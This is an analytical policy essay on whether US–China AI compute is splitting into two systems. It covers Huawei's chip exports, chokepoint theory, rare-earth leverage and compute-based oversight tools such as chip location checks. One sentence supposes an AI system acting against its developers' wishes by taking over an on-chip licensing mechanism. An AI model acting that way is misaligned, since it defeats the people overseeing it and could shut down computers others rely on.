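A second compute system would be more complete if it also supplied countries outside China. Huawei has tried to win customers abroad since at least 2025, when it offered small numbers of its older Ascend 910B chips in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. It also opened a public cloud region in Cairo in 2024, which gives it local customers it could later offer Ascend chips.

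In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips by 2026, but the ministry withdrew the statement a day later. The United States had warned the week before that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break its export rules. It is unclear how much this influenced the Malaysian government, but the warning gave any company with American suppliers a strong reason to avoid Huawei. Even if all 3,000 had been 910Cs, they would have provided only about as much computing power as 2,400 Nvidia H100s.

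The American AI Exports Program, which President Trump ordered in July 2025, encourages groups of companies to sell complete packages of chips, data-centre equipment, models and applications abroad, with diplomatic and financial help from the government. The United States has far more to sell than China. Feldgoise and colleagues note that American companies designed nearly all the AI chips now in data centres, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google together have more than half of the cloud market.

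The November rule makes the American offer less attractive to Malaysia, Thailand and the other three countries, because their own companies now need permission for chips they could previously buy freely. Huawei could benefit, but only once it has chips to spare. Until then, these countries will probably accept the conditions or rent from American cloud companies.

### The layers compared

The table applies the test to each layer as of December 2026. Its last column shows how much the two sides still share, which can be a lot even where each could manage alone.

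| Layer | Could China go on alone? | Could the American side go on alone? | What they still share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | No, not for advanced chips | Yes, but losing Chinese minerals would hurt | Imported machines in Chinese factories |
| Chips | Only with far fewer and weaker chips | Yes | Nvidia chips, imported, smuggled or rented |
| Software | Yes for running models; with difficulty for training and chip design | Yes | PyTorch, CUDA and chip design software |
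| Data centres | Yes, with perhaps a quarter less compute | Yes, but some Asian operators would lose many tenants | Rented data centres, mainly in South-East Asia |
| Models | Yes, but progress would be slower | Yes, probably at a higher price | Chinese open-weight models; distillation of American ones |
| Customers | Yes, for chips | Yes, but toolmakers would lose a large market | Private buyers on both sides |

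### What would deepen or reverse the split

Cutting China off could leave the world with two large compute systems, or with one large system and a much smaller one that struggles to grow. The outcome depends on how quickly China can expand its own production. Rhodium Group's scenarios illustrate this by comparing the compute installed in the United States with all the compute that Chinese companies can use, at home or abroad.

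| Scenario | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, slow growth in Chinese chip output | Gap in 2030, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington lets Chinese companies rent from large American cloud companies | 7× | 5× | 3× |
| Washington strictly enforces its controls and withdraws H200 licences | 12× | 17× | 5× |

Without the strict measures, the gap in 2027 would be about 6 times in the second scenario. If the American total stays the same, a doubling of the gap to 12 times means Chinese companies lose half the compute they would otherwise have. Rhodium Group thinks a muddled course between the two scenarios is most likely.

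Several events in early 2027 could widen the split. The current trade truce ends on 10 January, and if it collapses, China could restrict minerals and the United States could tighten controls on chips or tools. After the deadline of 17 February, the bureau's decisions on licences will show whether it intends to end Chinese rentals or only to supervise them. The Remote Access Security Act would close the remaining route through data centres in the United States.

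These measures would separate the two sides, but China's system would become self-sufficient only through progress inside China. The clearest signs would be CXMT making advanced memory in volume, Chinese lithography machines working reliably on SMIC's advanced lines, and an independent developer training a leading model on Ascend chips.

A deal could bring the two sides closer again. Washington could license rentals through American cloud companies, and Beijing could let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Chinese developers would almost certainly take the compute, since they have sought out Nvidia chips at every opportunity. But Beijing kept supporting its own chipmakers when Washington loosened the controls in 2025 and 2026, so a deal would probably slow the split without ending it.

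## Whether a second supplier weakens chokepoint power

A second supplier of AI chips reduces American power only over the buyers it can supply. Huawei makes so few chips, and China needs them so badly, that in 2026 Huawei could supply at most a few small countries. China has restrained Washington more effectively by restricting exports of rare earths, a group of metals whose processing it dominates.

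### Where chokepoint power comes from

Global networks tend to form around a few hubs, because each new user gains most by joining the hub that others already use. *Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) argues that a government with legal authority over a hub can cut others off (the chokepoint effect) and watch what they do (the panopticon effect). The paper's main example is SWIFT, a messaging service based in Belgium that about 11,000 financial institutions use to send payment instructions. American officials obtained SWIFT's records after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks.

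Governments also need laws that let them use their position. Farrell and Newman note that the United States could watch much of the world's internet traffic but had no legal means of making its companies cut other countries off. In AI chips, it has both the position and the legal means, through its foreign direct product rules and the Bureau of Industry and Security.

Cutting a country off can make it harder to monitor. When Washington restricted Americans from supporting advanced chipmaking in China, American companies withdrew their staff from Chinese factories. Triolo, a critic of the controls who advises companies on China, writes in *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* that the withdrawals greatly reduced what the industry knows about China's progress.

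A hub's value to its owner depends on how badly others need it. As the economist Eichengreen recounts, Albert Hirschman showed in a 1945 book that a country can arrange its trade so that an interruption would hurt its partners more than itself. Hirschman called the resulting power the influence effect, which is large when a partner has nowhere else to buy.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn this into a condition. A buyer gives in to a demand only if:

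cost of complying ≤ value of trading with access − value of trading without it

The right-hand side is the most the dominant country can demand. That country can raise this limit by selling better chips or by making the alternatives worse.

The same model implies that power falls quickly once an alternative appears. Suppose one supplier receives a share s of a buyer's spending on some input, and ε measures how easily the buyer can replace one supplier's product with another's. In the standard version of the model, losing that supplier multiplies the effective cost of the input by (1 − s)^(−1/(ε − 1)). If ε is 3:

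- At a 95% share, losing the supplier makes the input about 4.5 times as expensive.
- At 85%, it makes it about 2.6 times as expensive.
- At 50%, it makes it about 1.4 times as expensive.

So the first ten percentage points of diversification help the buyer more than the next thirty-five. American designers produce between 94% and 98% of the combined American and Chinese output of AI compute, and a small change matters most when their share is that high. But the formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can meet any demand at the old price, and Huawei can't fill its existing orders.

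The United States uses its position in AI chips for three purposes:

- **Denying China:** keeping Chinese companies and the Chinese military from getting as much compute as they want.
- **Setting terms for third countries:** making access conditional on, for example, better security or fewer ties to Huawei.
- **Buying time:** staying ahead for long enough to do something useful with the lead.

### The argument that a second supplier weakens it

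Critics of the controls expect all of this power to decline. Their reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A buyer accepts conditions only while losing access would cost more than complying.
2. A second supplier reduces the cost of losing access.
3. Huawei is becoming a second supplier.
4. Therefore China and other buyers will be increasingly able to refuse American conditions, and the American lead will be worth less.

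The theory supports the first two steps. *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence* (Drezner 2020) defines weaponized interdependence as a bargaining advantage "in a contained system", so the advantage should shrink when buyers can leave. Farrell and Newman give oil as an example of a market with too many suppliers for any government to control in this way.

However, the buyer who suffers from a cutoff isn't always the one who decides how to respond. ByteDance and Alibaba wanted Nvidia's H200s in 2026, but Beijing let in very few. The Chinese government was willing to have its companies go without the chips, so the American offer gave Washington little influence.

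Whether Huawei is a second supplier depends on the customer, and for China it is. If the United States had cut off all chips and rentals ten years ago, Chinese developers would have had almost no way to add AI compute. If it did so today, they would lose perhaps a quarter of the compute they use, but they could slowly add more with Huawei's chips. The United States therefore already has less power to deny China compute than it once did.

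Chokepoint power has weakened much less further up the supply chain. Huawei offers a second source of AI chips, but SMIC has no alternative supplier of advanced lithography machines, and CXMT has barely begun to make the memory that Huawei needs. Washington and its allies withhold tools and memory, which still limits how many chips Huawei can sell. A foreign government that bought Ascends to escape American control would still depend indirectly on the same machines.

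### A small buyer and a large buyer

Whether a third country could replace US chips with Huawei's depends almost entirely on the size of its order. Huawei is expected to produce about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, and Nvidia about 23 million. Suppose Beijing allowed Huawei to export 50,000 H100-equivalents, about 6% of its output, and the United States cut off one buyer completely. The table shows how much of its lost supply that buyer could replace if it got all of those exports.

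| Compute the buyer wants (H100-equivalents) | Share of Huawei's 2026 output | Share of Nvidia's 2026 output | Need left unmet after a cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.3% | 0.1% | None |
| 100,000 | 11% | 0.4% | 50% |
| 1,000,000 | 114% | 4.3% | 95% |

Huawei may be a real alternative for a country that wants 20,000 AI chips, but not for one that wants a million, which is more than Huawei's total output. Even small buyers would have to compete, because exports of 50,000 chips would fill only two orders of 20,000.

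It takes about 39,000 Ascend 950s to provide 20,000 H100-equivalents. At September's prices, that many 950DTs would cost almost $1.5 billion, several times the price of the same rated compute on Nvidia's chips. The 950PR version would cost about $470 million, but its slow memory makes it a poor choice for training. If the Chinese option costs a billion dollars more, a buyer should still prefer American chips unless avoiding the conditions attached to them is worth the extra billion.

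China's own demand is the larger obstacle. In *The AI Export Dilemma*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, Winter-Levy (2024) judged that Beijing was unlikely to export chips while it had too few for itself. That still holds for ordinary commercial sales. Chinese companies were expected to rent more compute abroad in 2026 than Huawei would make. If the American rule of November 2026 ends many of those rentals, the companies will want even more chips at home, leaving fewer for export. So denying compute to China helps the United States keep its power over third countries, at least for now.

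Beijing might still give up 2% of Huawei's output to win an important customer. Chinese supply could also grow. In Epoch AI's deliberately optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year, and an order for a million would take only 6% to 8% of that.

### Malaysia and Egypt

Malaysia is a test of how much a small alternative supplier matters. In September 2026 its government was seriously considering Huawei's hardware for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to give the country more control over its data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). The chip is the Ascend 910C, one of those the United States warned buyers about in 2025. Wang (2026) notes in *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud* that the number of chips was unclear and that the government had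 announced no decision.

Even if Malaysia spent its whole budget on 950DTs at September's price, it would get only about 13,000 chips, or less than 1% of Huawei's 2026 output in H100-equivalents. But it would be the first foreign government known to have formally chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to a Ukrainian version of a Bloomberg report (Сизов, 2026, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*).

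Huawei is also competing to build an AI data centre for Egypt's government, which led the Trump administration to work on a rival bid, according to the same article. Egypt may therefore get a better American offer without buying any Ascend chips. An article from the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had argued that without a real American counteroffer, developing countries might pay little attention to Washington's complaints about Chinese technology.

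Malaysia has more to lose than the size of its national cloud project suggests. Its data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 was about 60 times the project's budget, and much of that industry runs on American chips that now need a licence. Washington could respond to a purchase from Huawei by delaying those licences, which gives it influence over the government's choice of supplier for the national cloud.

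### The argument that a split hardens control

Some people expect a split to strengthen those who control chips, at least within their own half of the world. They can point to American allies, each side's customers, and Chinese companies as groups over which control might tighten.

Triolo describes how American rules drew Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea into the dispute with China. The allies resisted partly because their companies earned so much in China. As Chinese factories switch to domestic tools, ASML and Tokyo Electron will have fewer sales to protect, and their governments will have less reason to refuse Washington.

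But the United States could also lose its allies' cooperation by pressing them too hard. Farrell and Newman considered allies' defection the most likely way for the United States to lose its power over global networks, because allies control important hubs themselves or could build alternatives. The Dutch government has the most direct authority over EUV machines. In 2025 it took control of Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a Chinese owner, just as Washington extended its restrictions to subsidiaries of listed firms. China then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and carmakers ran short of chips. No ally has broken with the United States over AI chips so far, but this kind of episode makes cooperation harder.

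Customers can become more dependent once they choose a side. The Emirati technology company G42 reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese companies and removed its Huawei equipment to win a partnership with Microsoft. According to Winter-Levy, Microsoft then complained repeatedly about how long Washington was taking to license the parts. G42 had already given up its alternative, so it could do little except wait. Clayton and colleagues' model predicts that a dominant country will demand that customers drop other suppliers, because it gains power when they do.

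A government that chose Ascend would face the same problem with Beijing. It would need Huawei for replacement chips and software support, and would compete with Chinese developers for both. Chinese companies already have to answer to Beijing when they buy Nvidia chips, which they once bought freely.

All this supports the claim that control tightens within each bloc, but the United States may not gain power overall, because it loses influence over the companies and countries that leave, even if it gains influence over those that stay. Buyers like Egypt have the most freedom before they choose, while both suppliers are still bidding. If they understand this, they will ask for long-term guarantees at the start or try to keep some equipment from each side.

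Clayton and colleagues suggest that a dominant country can keep its customers by binding itself to use its power less, which gives other countries less reason to build alternatives. The United States would find it hard to make such a promise credible because it has changed its chip rules every year since 2022.

### What China won with rare earths

China has also responded with a chokepoint of its own. Manufacturers use rare earths in magnets for electric motors, missiles and chipmaking equipment. On 4 April 2025 China's commerce ministry began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and for magnets containing them. According to Triolo, Chinese officials had been working on such a system since 2022, the year of the first broad American chip controls.

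On 9 October 2025 the ministry went much further. Its new rules covered foreign-made technology in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures*. They closely resemble the American foreign direct product rules.

Three weeks later, Trump and Xi reached a deal in South Korea. China suspended the October rules and agreed to end its investigations of American chip companies, according to a White House statement reported by Fortune (2025). It also promised general licences to export rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users. In return, the United States reportedly delayed the Affiliates Rule, its new restrictions on companies half-owned by listed ones, according to Clark Hill's *China Hits “Pause” on Rare-Earth Export Controls*.

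China gave up rules that had barely begun in exchange for the suspension of similarly new American rules, but it kept its April 2025 licensing system. In October 2025 Washington said that China had agreed to "effectively eliminate" its controls on critical minerals, but the White House dropped that claim after a summit in May 2026. Benchmark Minerals' *China's rare earth export controls show little sign of easing* interprets this as tacit acceptance of the licensing system.

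China has not won an end to American controls on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory, the things its chip industry needs most. The truce also didn't stop Washington from restricting remote access in November 2026. The threat of losing rare earths seems to have made Washington more cautious about some new restrictions, but it hasn't forced Washington to remove the most damaging old ones.

Beijing maintains the threat by renewing its concessions for short periods. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension of the October rules by only two months, AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports. The suspension now runs until 10 January 2027, and the two governments are still negotiating a broader trade deal, according to Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026). News came on 24 November,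 five days after the American rule on remote access took effect, that China had also extended a separate suspension covering minerals such as gallium and germanium until 27 January, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). At least in this case, China did not immediately retaliate against the American rule.

As with chips, every threat to withhold rare earths gives other countries a reason to find another source. Triolo expects the American effort to find one to cost hundreds of billions of dollars and take many years, and thinks China's licensing system will constrain American policy for a decade. That may be too pessimistic, because rare earth processing, though dirty and often unprofitable, is probably much easier to copy than EUV lithography.

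Until the United States has another source of rare earths, China's control of the supply also protects its chip industry. Before banning all servicing of SMIC's imported machines, Washington would have to consider how American carmakers and weapons manufacturers would be affected if China withheld rare-earth magnets in response. That threat gives Chinese toolmakers more time to replace the imported machines.

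### Control, diffusion or leverage

Winter-Levy interviewed dozens of officials, researchers and company representatives in several countries, and sorted American views on how the United States should use its position while it lasts into three strategies. Each depends on a different prediction of how soon China will become a serious exporter.

Supporters of *control* would sell the most advanced technology only to a small group of close allies. They tend to expect dramatic progress in AI within a few years, so even a short lead seems valuable to them. They also worry that Gulf governments could steal or seize what they host, and that more competitors would leave less time for safety testing. This strategy depends on the excluded countries having no other supplier. Its critics fear that those countries would turn to China and take their money there. Saudi Arabia, for example, had already invested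 $400 million in Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI.

*Diffusion* means selling American technology as widely and quickly as possible. Its supporters think that AI will spread gradually, as electricity did, and that customers who build on American systems will find it expensive to switch. They want to win customers before Huawei has chips to sell. China could become competitive in chips for running finished models before it does in chips for training. Nvidia and other companies that favour this approach would profit from it, as Winter-Levy points out, and the United States would give up most of its ability to ask for anything in return.

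With *leverage*, Washington would sell chips in exchange for concessions, which might be on AI security or on something unrelated, such as military bases. It would have to bargain soon, before Chinese production reduces the value of what it is offering. It would also have to judge that value correctly, since asking for too little would give up a scarce technology for less than it is worth, and asking for too much may send the buyer to China. Negotiations also cause delays, and setting separate limits for each country could offend governments by showing how much Washington trusts each of them.

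The choice between these strategies depends partly on how many chips a country wants. For now, leverage should work best on countries that want hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents, because Huawei has far fewer to spare. Huawei might have enough by 2030 under Epoch AI's optimistic assumptions. For a country that wants 20,000, tough conditions could do little except lead it to buy from Huawei, so a quick and attractive offer makes more sense.

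American policy has not consistently followed one strategy. When Washington dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that officials could keep balancing the three aims or strongly favour one. Officials have since promoted exports through the American AI Exports Program while requiring more licences in South-East Asia, so a Malaysian company could reasonably be unsure whether the United States wants to sell it chips.

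### How much time a compute gap buys

Some supporters of the controls care less about bargaining than about staying ahead. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, by Barath Harithas, describes export controls as one half of a plan and expanding American compute as the other. On this view, the controls succeed if the American lead grows, even if Chinese chips keep improving. These supporters hope the United States will use its lead to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

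Harithas projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators by the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million. The Chinese figure was probably too high. It included 1.9 million Huawei chips for 2024 and 2025, but SemiAnalysis later estimated shipments of about 1.3 million for those years. It also included large expected sales of Nvidia's H20, which Washington banned for part of 2025.

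Harithas objects to relying on such totals. China doesn't need as much compute as the United States to train a leading model, provided it can concentrate enough in one place for a single developer. Harithas estimated that China could already match the largest American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000 chips, but expected the gap to matter more by 2030, when a single model might require millions. China could also reduce its disadvantage by using more efficient training methods or splitting a training run between several data centres.

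Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030 give a rough idea of how a second supplier affects the delay that controls can cause. If total American compute doubles every year, a country with half as much is one year behind, and one with a quarter as much is two years behind. In general, a country with 1/G as much compute is log₂(G) years behind.

| 2030 scenario | Chinese chip output grows slowly | Chinese chip output grows fast |
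|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies can rent from large American cloud companies | 5× gap, 2.3 years | 3× gap, 1.6 years |
| Strict controls and no H200 licences | 17× gap, 4.1 years | 5× gap, 2.3 years |
| **Extra time from strict controls** | **1.8 years** | **0.7 years** |

If Chinese output grows fast, strict controls add less than half as much extra time. They still add some, because Chinese companies would have fewer foreign chips to use alongside domestic ones. All of these periods would be shorter if American compute grew faster than assumed, since the United States would then have passed China's level more recently. They also measure only hardware, and Chinese developers have repeatedly released models closer to the best American ones than their share of the world's compute would suggest.

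## What a split does to oversight of dangerous AI

If the world's compute splits in two, Washington and Beijing can each refuse to supply their own chips, but neither can stop a training run on the other's. China's small share of the world's compute could still be enough to train a dangerous model, because the amount needed doesn't depend on how much compute other countries have.

Oversight here means an authority's ability to learn of, set conditions on, or stop the training and use of dangerous AI systems. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for doing this through chips. Data, algorithms and trained models are information, which people can copy at almost no cost, whereas a chip can do only a limited amount of work at once and its holder can cut off other users. The paper also argues that governments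 have to watch how developers train models as well as how people use them, because a thief or a customer can run a finished model on too few chips for anyone to notice.

### The four properties of compute

Sastry and colleagues list four properties that make compute governable: authorities can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and it comes from very few suppliers.

Detection would still work fairly well after a split. A server with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 100,000 H100s need about 128 megawatts, not counting cooling. Matching their rated compute would take about 196,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s, which would fill 24 of the largest Atlas 950 SuperPoDs and cover 24,000 square metres, more than three football pitches. Weaker chips therefore make a Chinese cluster bigger and easier to spot from a satellite. An operator could still hide a cluster underground or inside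 another industrial site, or spread a training run over several smaller data centres if the methods for doing so improve.

But finding a data centre doesn't show what its chips are doing. An authority needs the operator's records to learn that. Washington can demand them from an American cloud company and has some leverage over a Malaysian operator that wants more Nvidia chips, but it has none over a data centre in Inner Mongolia full of Ascend chips. The American rule on remote access could therefore reduce what Washington sees if Chinese developers respond by moving their training to China.

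A split does more to weaken the power to deny chips to a developer. A sole supplier can block a developer by refusing to supply it, but a developer with two possible suppliers needs only one of them to agree. The laxer supplier therefore sets the standard for as many chips as it can spare.

A split makes China's compute harder to measure because Huawei publishes much less about its sales than Nvidia, which reports to investors every quarter. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have between 1.8 and 4.8 million H100-equivalents of compute available. The gap of 3 million is enough for thirty clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents each.

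A split creates two AI chip supply chains, each of them concentrated. Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese-designed compute, and SMIC makes most of China's advanced dies, so Beijing is gaining chokepoints of its own. Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that denying chips to China would encourage it to build "a wholly separate supply chain", which would make AI harder to govern through compute. China's supply chain is still far from separate, since SMIC depends on imported machines. Foreign governments can limit how many chips China makes by restricting access to those machines, but this doesn't let them control what developers do with the chips.

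### Licences and customer checks

Most of the existing and proposed tools for overseeing AI through chips work only on American chips. An export licence lets the government set conditions before a sale. After the sale, customer checks require cloud companies to know who is renting their chips and how many. In 2023 President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require such checks when foreigners rent enough compute for a training run of 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues estimated that renting this much would cost at least $100 million, so the checks would not have affected individuals or university labs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

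A government could also require cloud companies to ask for a safety audit before letting a customer run a model at large scale. If the customer broke the rules, the company could cut off access within minutes.

The most drastic proposal puts the licence inside the chip, where a small processor would hold a digitally signed certificate that a regulator renews periodically. If the certificate expired, the chip would slow down or stop. Sastry and colleagues think this may be justified only where the expected harm is extremely high, because hackers, or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, could take over the mechanism and shut down computers that people depend on.

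### How location verification works

The Chip Security Act, which members of Congress introduced in May 2025, is more modest. It would require exporters to give the government a reliable way of checking whether an advanced chip has been smuggled. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) lists several options, including on-site audits, certification by an American company that controls the chips, and location checks over a network, known as pings. A ping works roughly like this:

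1. A trusted server at a known location sends a message to the chip.
2. The chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, which proves its identity.
3. The server measures how long the reply took. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply that takes 5 milliseconds for the round trip comes from at most 500 kilometres away.

Shenzhen is about 2,500 kilometres from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip there would need at least 25 milliseconds to reply to a server in the Malaysian capital. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner than the speed of light allows. The reply time shows only the chip's maximum distance from the server, which receives none of the data the chip is processing.

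Verifying chip locations would cost little. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* cites estimates that the software update would cost less than $1 million and that the system would need 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each. The servers would therefore cost at most $12.5 million a year, about the price of 310 Nvidia B300s.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the checks "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could implement the checks, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia has not confirmed this. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that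 mandatory location checks would give attackers a new way into the chips.

The bill may also be too weak. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the March 2026 version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a mechanism and would accept "periodic" audits. An operator that knows when inspectors are coming can move chips in or out beforehand. A later version, which Huizenga (2026) proposed as an amendment in June, begins with an official assessment of the possible mechanisms.

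Congress may soon settle the matter. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) lists the act as one of three bills that lawmakers want to add to the annual defence bill, along with the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the additions on 3 December (*Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, Political Wire, 2026). According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval they needed before going into the bill, and the AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

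Location checks would make smuggling harder, which would help the United States limit how much compute Chinese developers have. They would help much less with overseeing dangerous AI directly. A chip in Malaysia would pass the check even if a Chinese developer were renting it to train a model, and Huawei's Ascend chips will never respond to location checks from American servers.

### China's questions about the H20

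On 21 July 2025, before Chinese officials questioned Nvidia, China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign manufacturers might have built hidden functions, or backdoors, into some chips, and suggested that people in sensitive positions use Chinese ones. A few days later the White House published an AI plan that recommended exploring location verification.

On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain the security risks of the H20, a chip Washington had just allowed it to sell in China again. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the notice. The notice cites American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and a claim, attributed to unnamed American experts, that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature.

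Nvidia had reason to worry about what might follow the summons, even though the summons itself was not a penalty and the likely fines were at most 500,000 yuan (about $70,000). In 2023 the same regulator reviewed the American memory-chip maker Micron and failed it within two months. Operators of critical infrastructure then had to stop buying Micron's products, and many other Chinese companies became wary of them.

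Nvidia denied all the allegations. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it compared a remote shutdown function to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake, and said such functions would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". It also cited the Clipper chip, a 1993 American encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found serious flaws.

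By mid-August, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of companies discouraging them from using the H20, especially for government work, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The notices did not ban the chip (Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

The American proposals gave Beijing a reason to distrust Nvidia, but they probably weren't the main cause. Beijing already wanted companies to buy Chinese chips, and it later held back the H200 as well. The Chip Security Act also does not call for the function that worried Chinese regulators most, a kill switch that could disable a chip remotely. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, writes in *The Chip Security Act* that the text rules out reading it as such a requirement. But that legal promise may not reassure foreign buyers, who can't easily confirm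 that software which reports a chip's location does nothing else.

Transformer raises the possibility that a tracking requirement will drive buyers in other countries to Huawei. No government is known to have switched for this reason, and most large buyers couldn't, because Huawei has so few chips to sell. If it had many more, the United States could lose both the sales and the oversight as a result of the requirement.

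### How much a small share can train

An oversight system covering only American chips could miss a training run as large as the largest American runs of around 2025. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, about the size those runs used, would take only 11% of Huawei's expected output for 2026, even though Huawei is expected to produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia that year.

A training run's length is the number of operations divided by the speed of the cluster. Sastry and colleagues assume that an H100 can perform 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and that a training run uses 30% of this capacity. They put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

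| Cluster (H100-equivalents) | Share of Huawei's 2026 output | Time for 2 × 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations | Time for 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2.3% | 39 days | 6 months | 5 years |
| 100,000 | 11% | 8 days | 39 days | 13 months |
| 500,000 | 57% | 2 days | 8 days | 11 weeks |

A cluster with 11% of Huawei's output could thus reach the threshold in the 2023 order in less than six weeks.

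These training times are optimistic for Huawei. If its software let developers use only 20% of the chips' rated speed, each run would take 50% longer. Excluding the 950PR, whose slow memory makes it unsuitable for most training, Huawei's output falls to about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and the cluster would use 20% of that. And DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on older Ascends shows that having enough chips doesn't guarantee a finished model.

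Still, DeepSeek is already planning a cluster of nearly this size in Inner Mongolia, with about 80,000 H100-equivalents. It intends to run models there, but no condition in an American export licence could stop it from training one there.

China's small share limits how large a model its developers can train. A training run of 10²⁷ operations would occupy the 100,000-chip cluster for more than a year, while the largest American runs are probably well above 10²⁶. The shortage of Chinese chips therefore protects much more against dangers that appear only in the very largest models than against those that a model trained with 10²⁶ operations could already pose. Better training methods also keep making such models more capable.

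### Why Chinese models are only months behind

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best model with downloadable weights, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models on 3 December 2026, according to AI researcher Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). In October, shortly before that model came out, Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. Benchmark scores may overstate the trailing models' abilities, and American companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Even so, the gap in capability is far smaller than the gap in compute.

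Rhodium Group's projections for 2027 imply that the United States will have six to seven times as much compute as Chinese companies can use, unless Washington enforces its controls strictly. If everyone's compute doubles each year, that is a lag of about 2.7 years. More efficient training shortens the lag. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability also halves each year, a developer with 1/G as much compute as the leader reaches the leader's present level in ½ × log₂(G) years. For the Rhodium Group figures, that is about 1.3 to 1.4 years, which is still much longer than three months.

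Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) credits DeepSeek's cheap models to better memory management and synthetic (computer-generated) training data, and concludes that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint. Sastry and colleagues had anticipated the problem but concluded more narrowly that efficiency makes existing abilities cheaper for everyone, while the developers with the most compute can use the same methods to move further ahead. Their argument fits the evidence better, since the leading models still come from the companies with the most chips.

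Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, probably explains some of the remaining difference. The American company that built the stronger model has already done the long trial and error that made those answers good. The Chinese developer still needs a capable model of its own to start from, so distillation saves only part of the compute.

On 8 September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale", The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. According to a Reuters report, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), one American official said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

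Distillation also gets around oversight. An American company may test its model for dangerous abilities, watch how customers use it and block suspicious accounts. Another model trained on its answers can acquire some of the same abilities without any of those protections. Chip controls don't address this, but American companies can check who is using their models and limit how much they use them. Chatham House recommends such limits as one layer of control, alongside training thresholds and identity checks for cloud customers.

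Supporters of chip controls can fairly reply that the three-month gap reflects Chinese developers' access to Nvidia's chips, which they still use for most of their training. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the Chip Security Act, says that Chinese founders themselves call compute, not money or engineers, the main limit on their progress. Moonshot expects that its major releases would take at least twice as long without overseas compute, which supports the same argument. A more complete split would probably widen the gap between models and give governments more time to prepare. It would also give the United States less leverage over the Chinese developers that did catch up.

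### A Chinese developer under Beijing's supervision

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model in China on Ascend chips equivalent to 100,000 H100s, and American officials think the model could help people make biological weapons. The officials might know about the data centre, but they couldn't inspect the training run or stop it, whereas Beijing could.

The Chinese government has authority over every company involved, from SMIC to the developer. It already decides how many H200s may enter the country and tells companies where to use them. Most of China's data centres have received state support. If Beijing required permits for large training runs, it could probably enforce them at least as well as Washington could.

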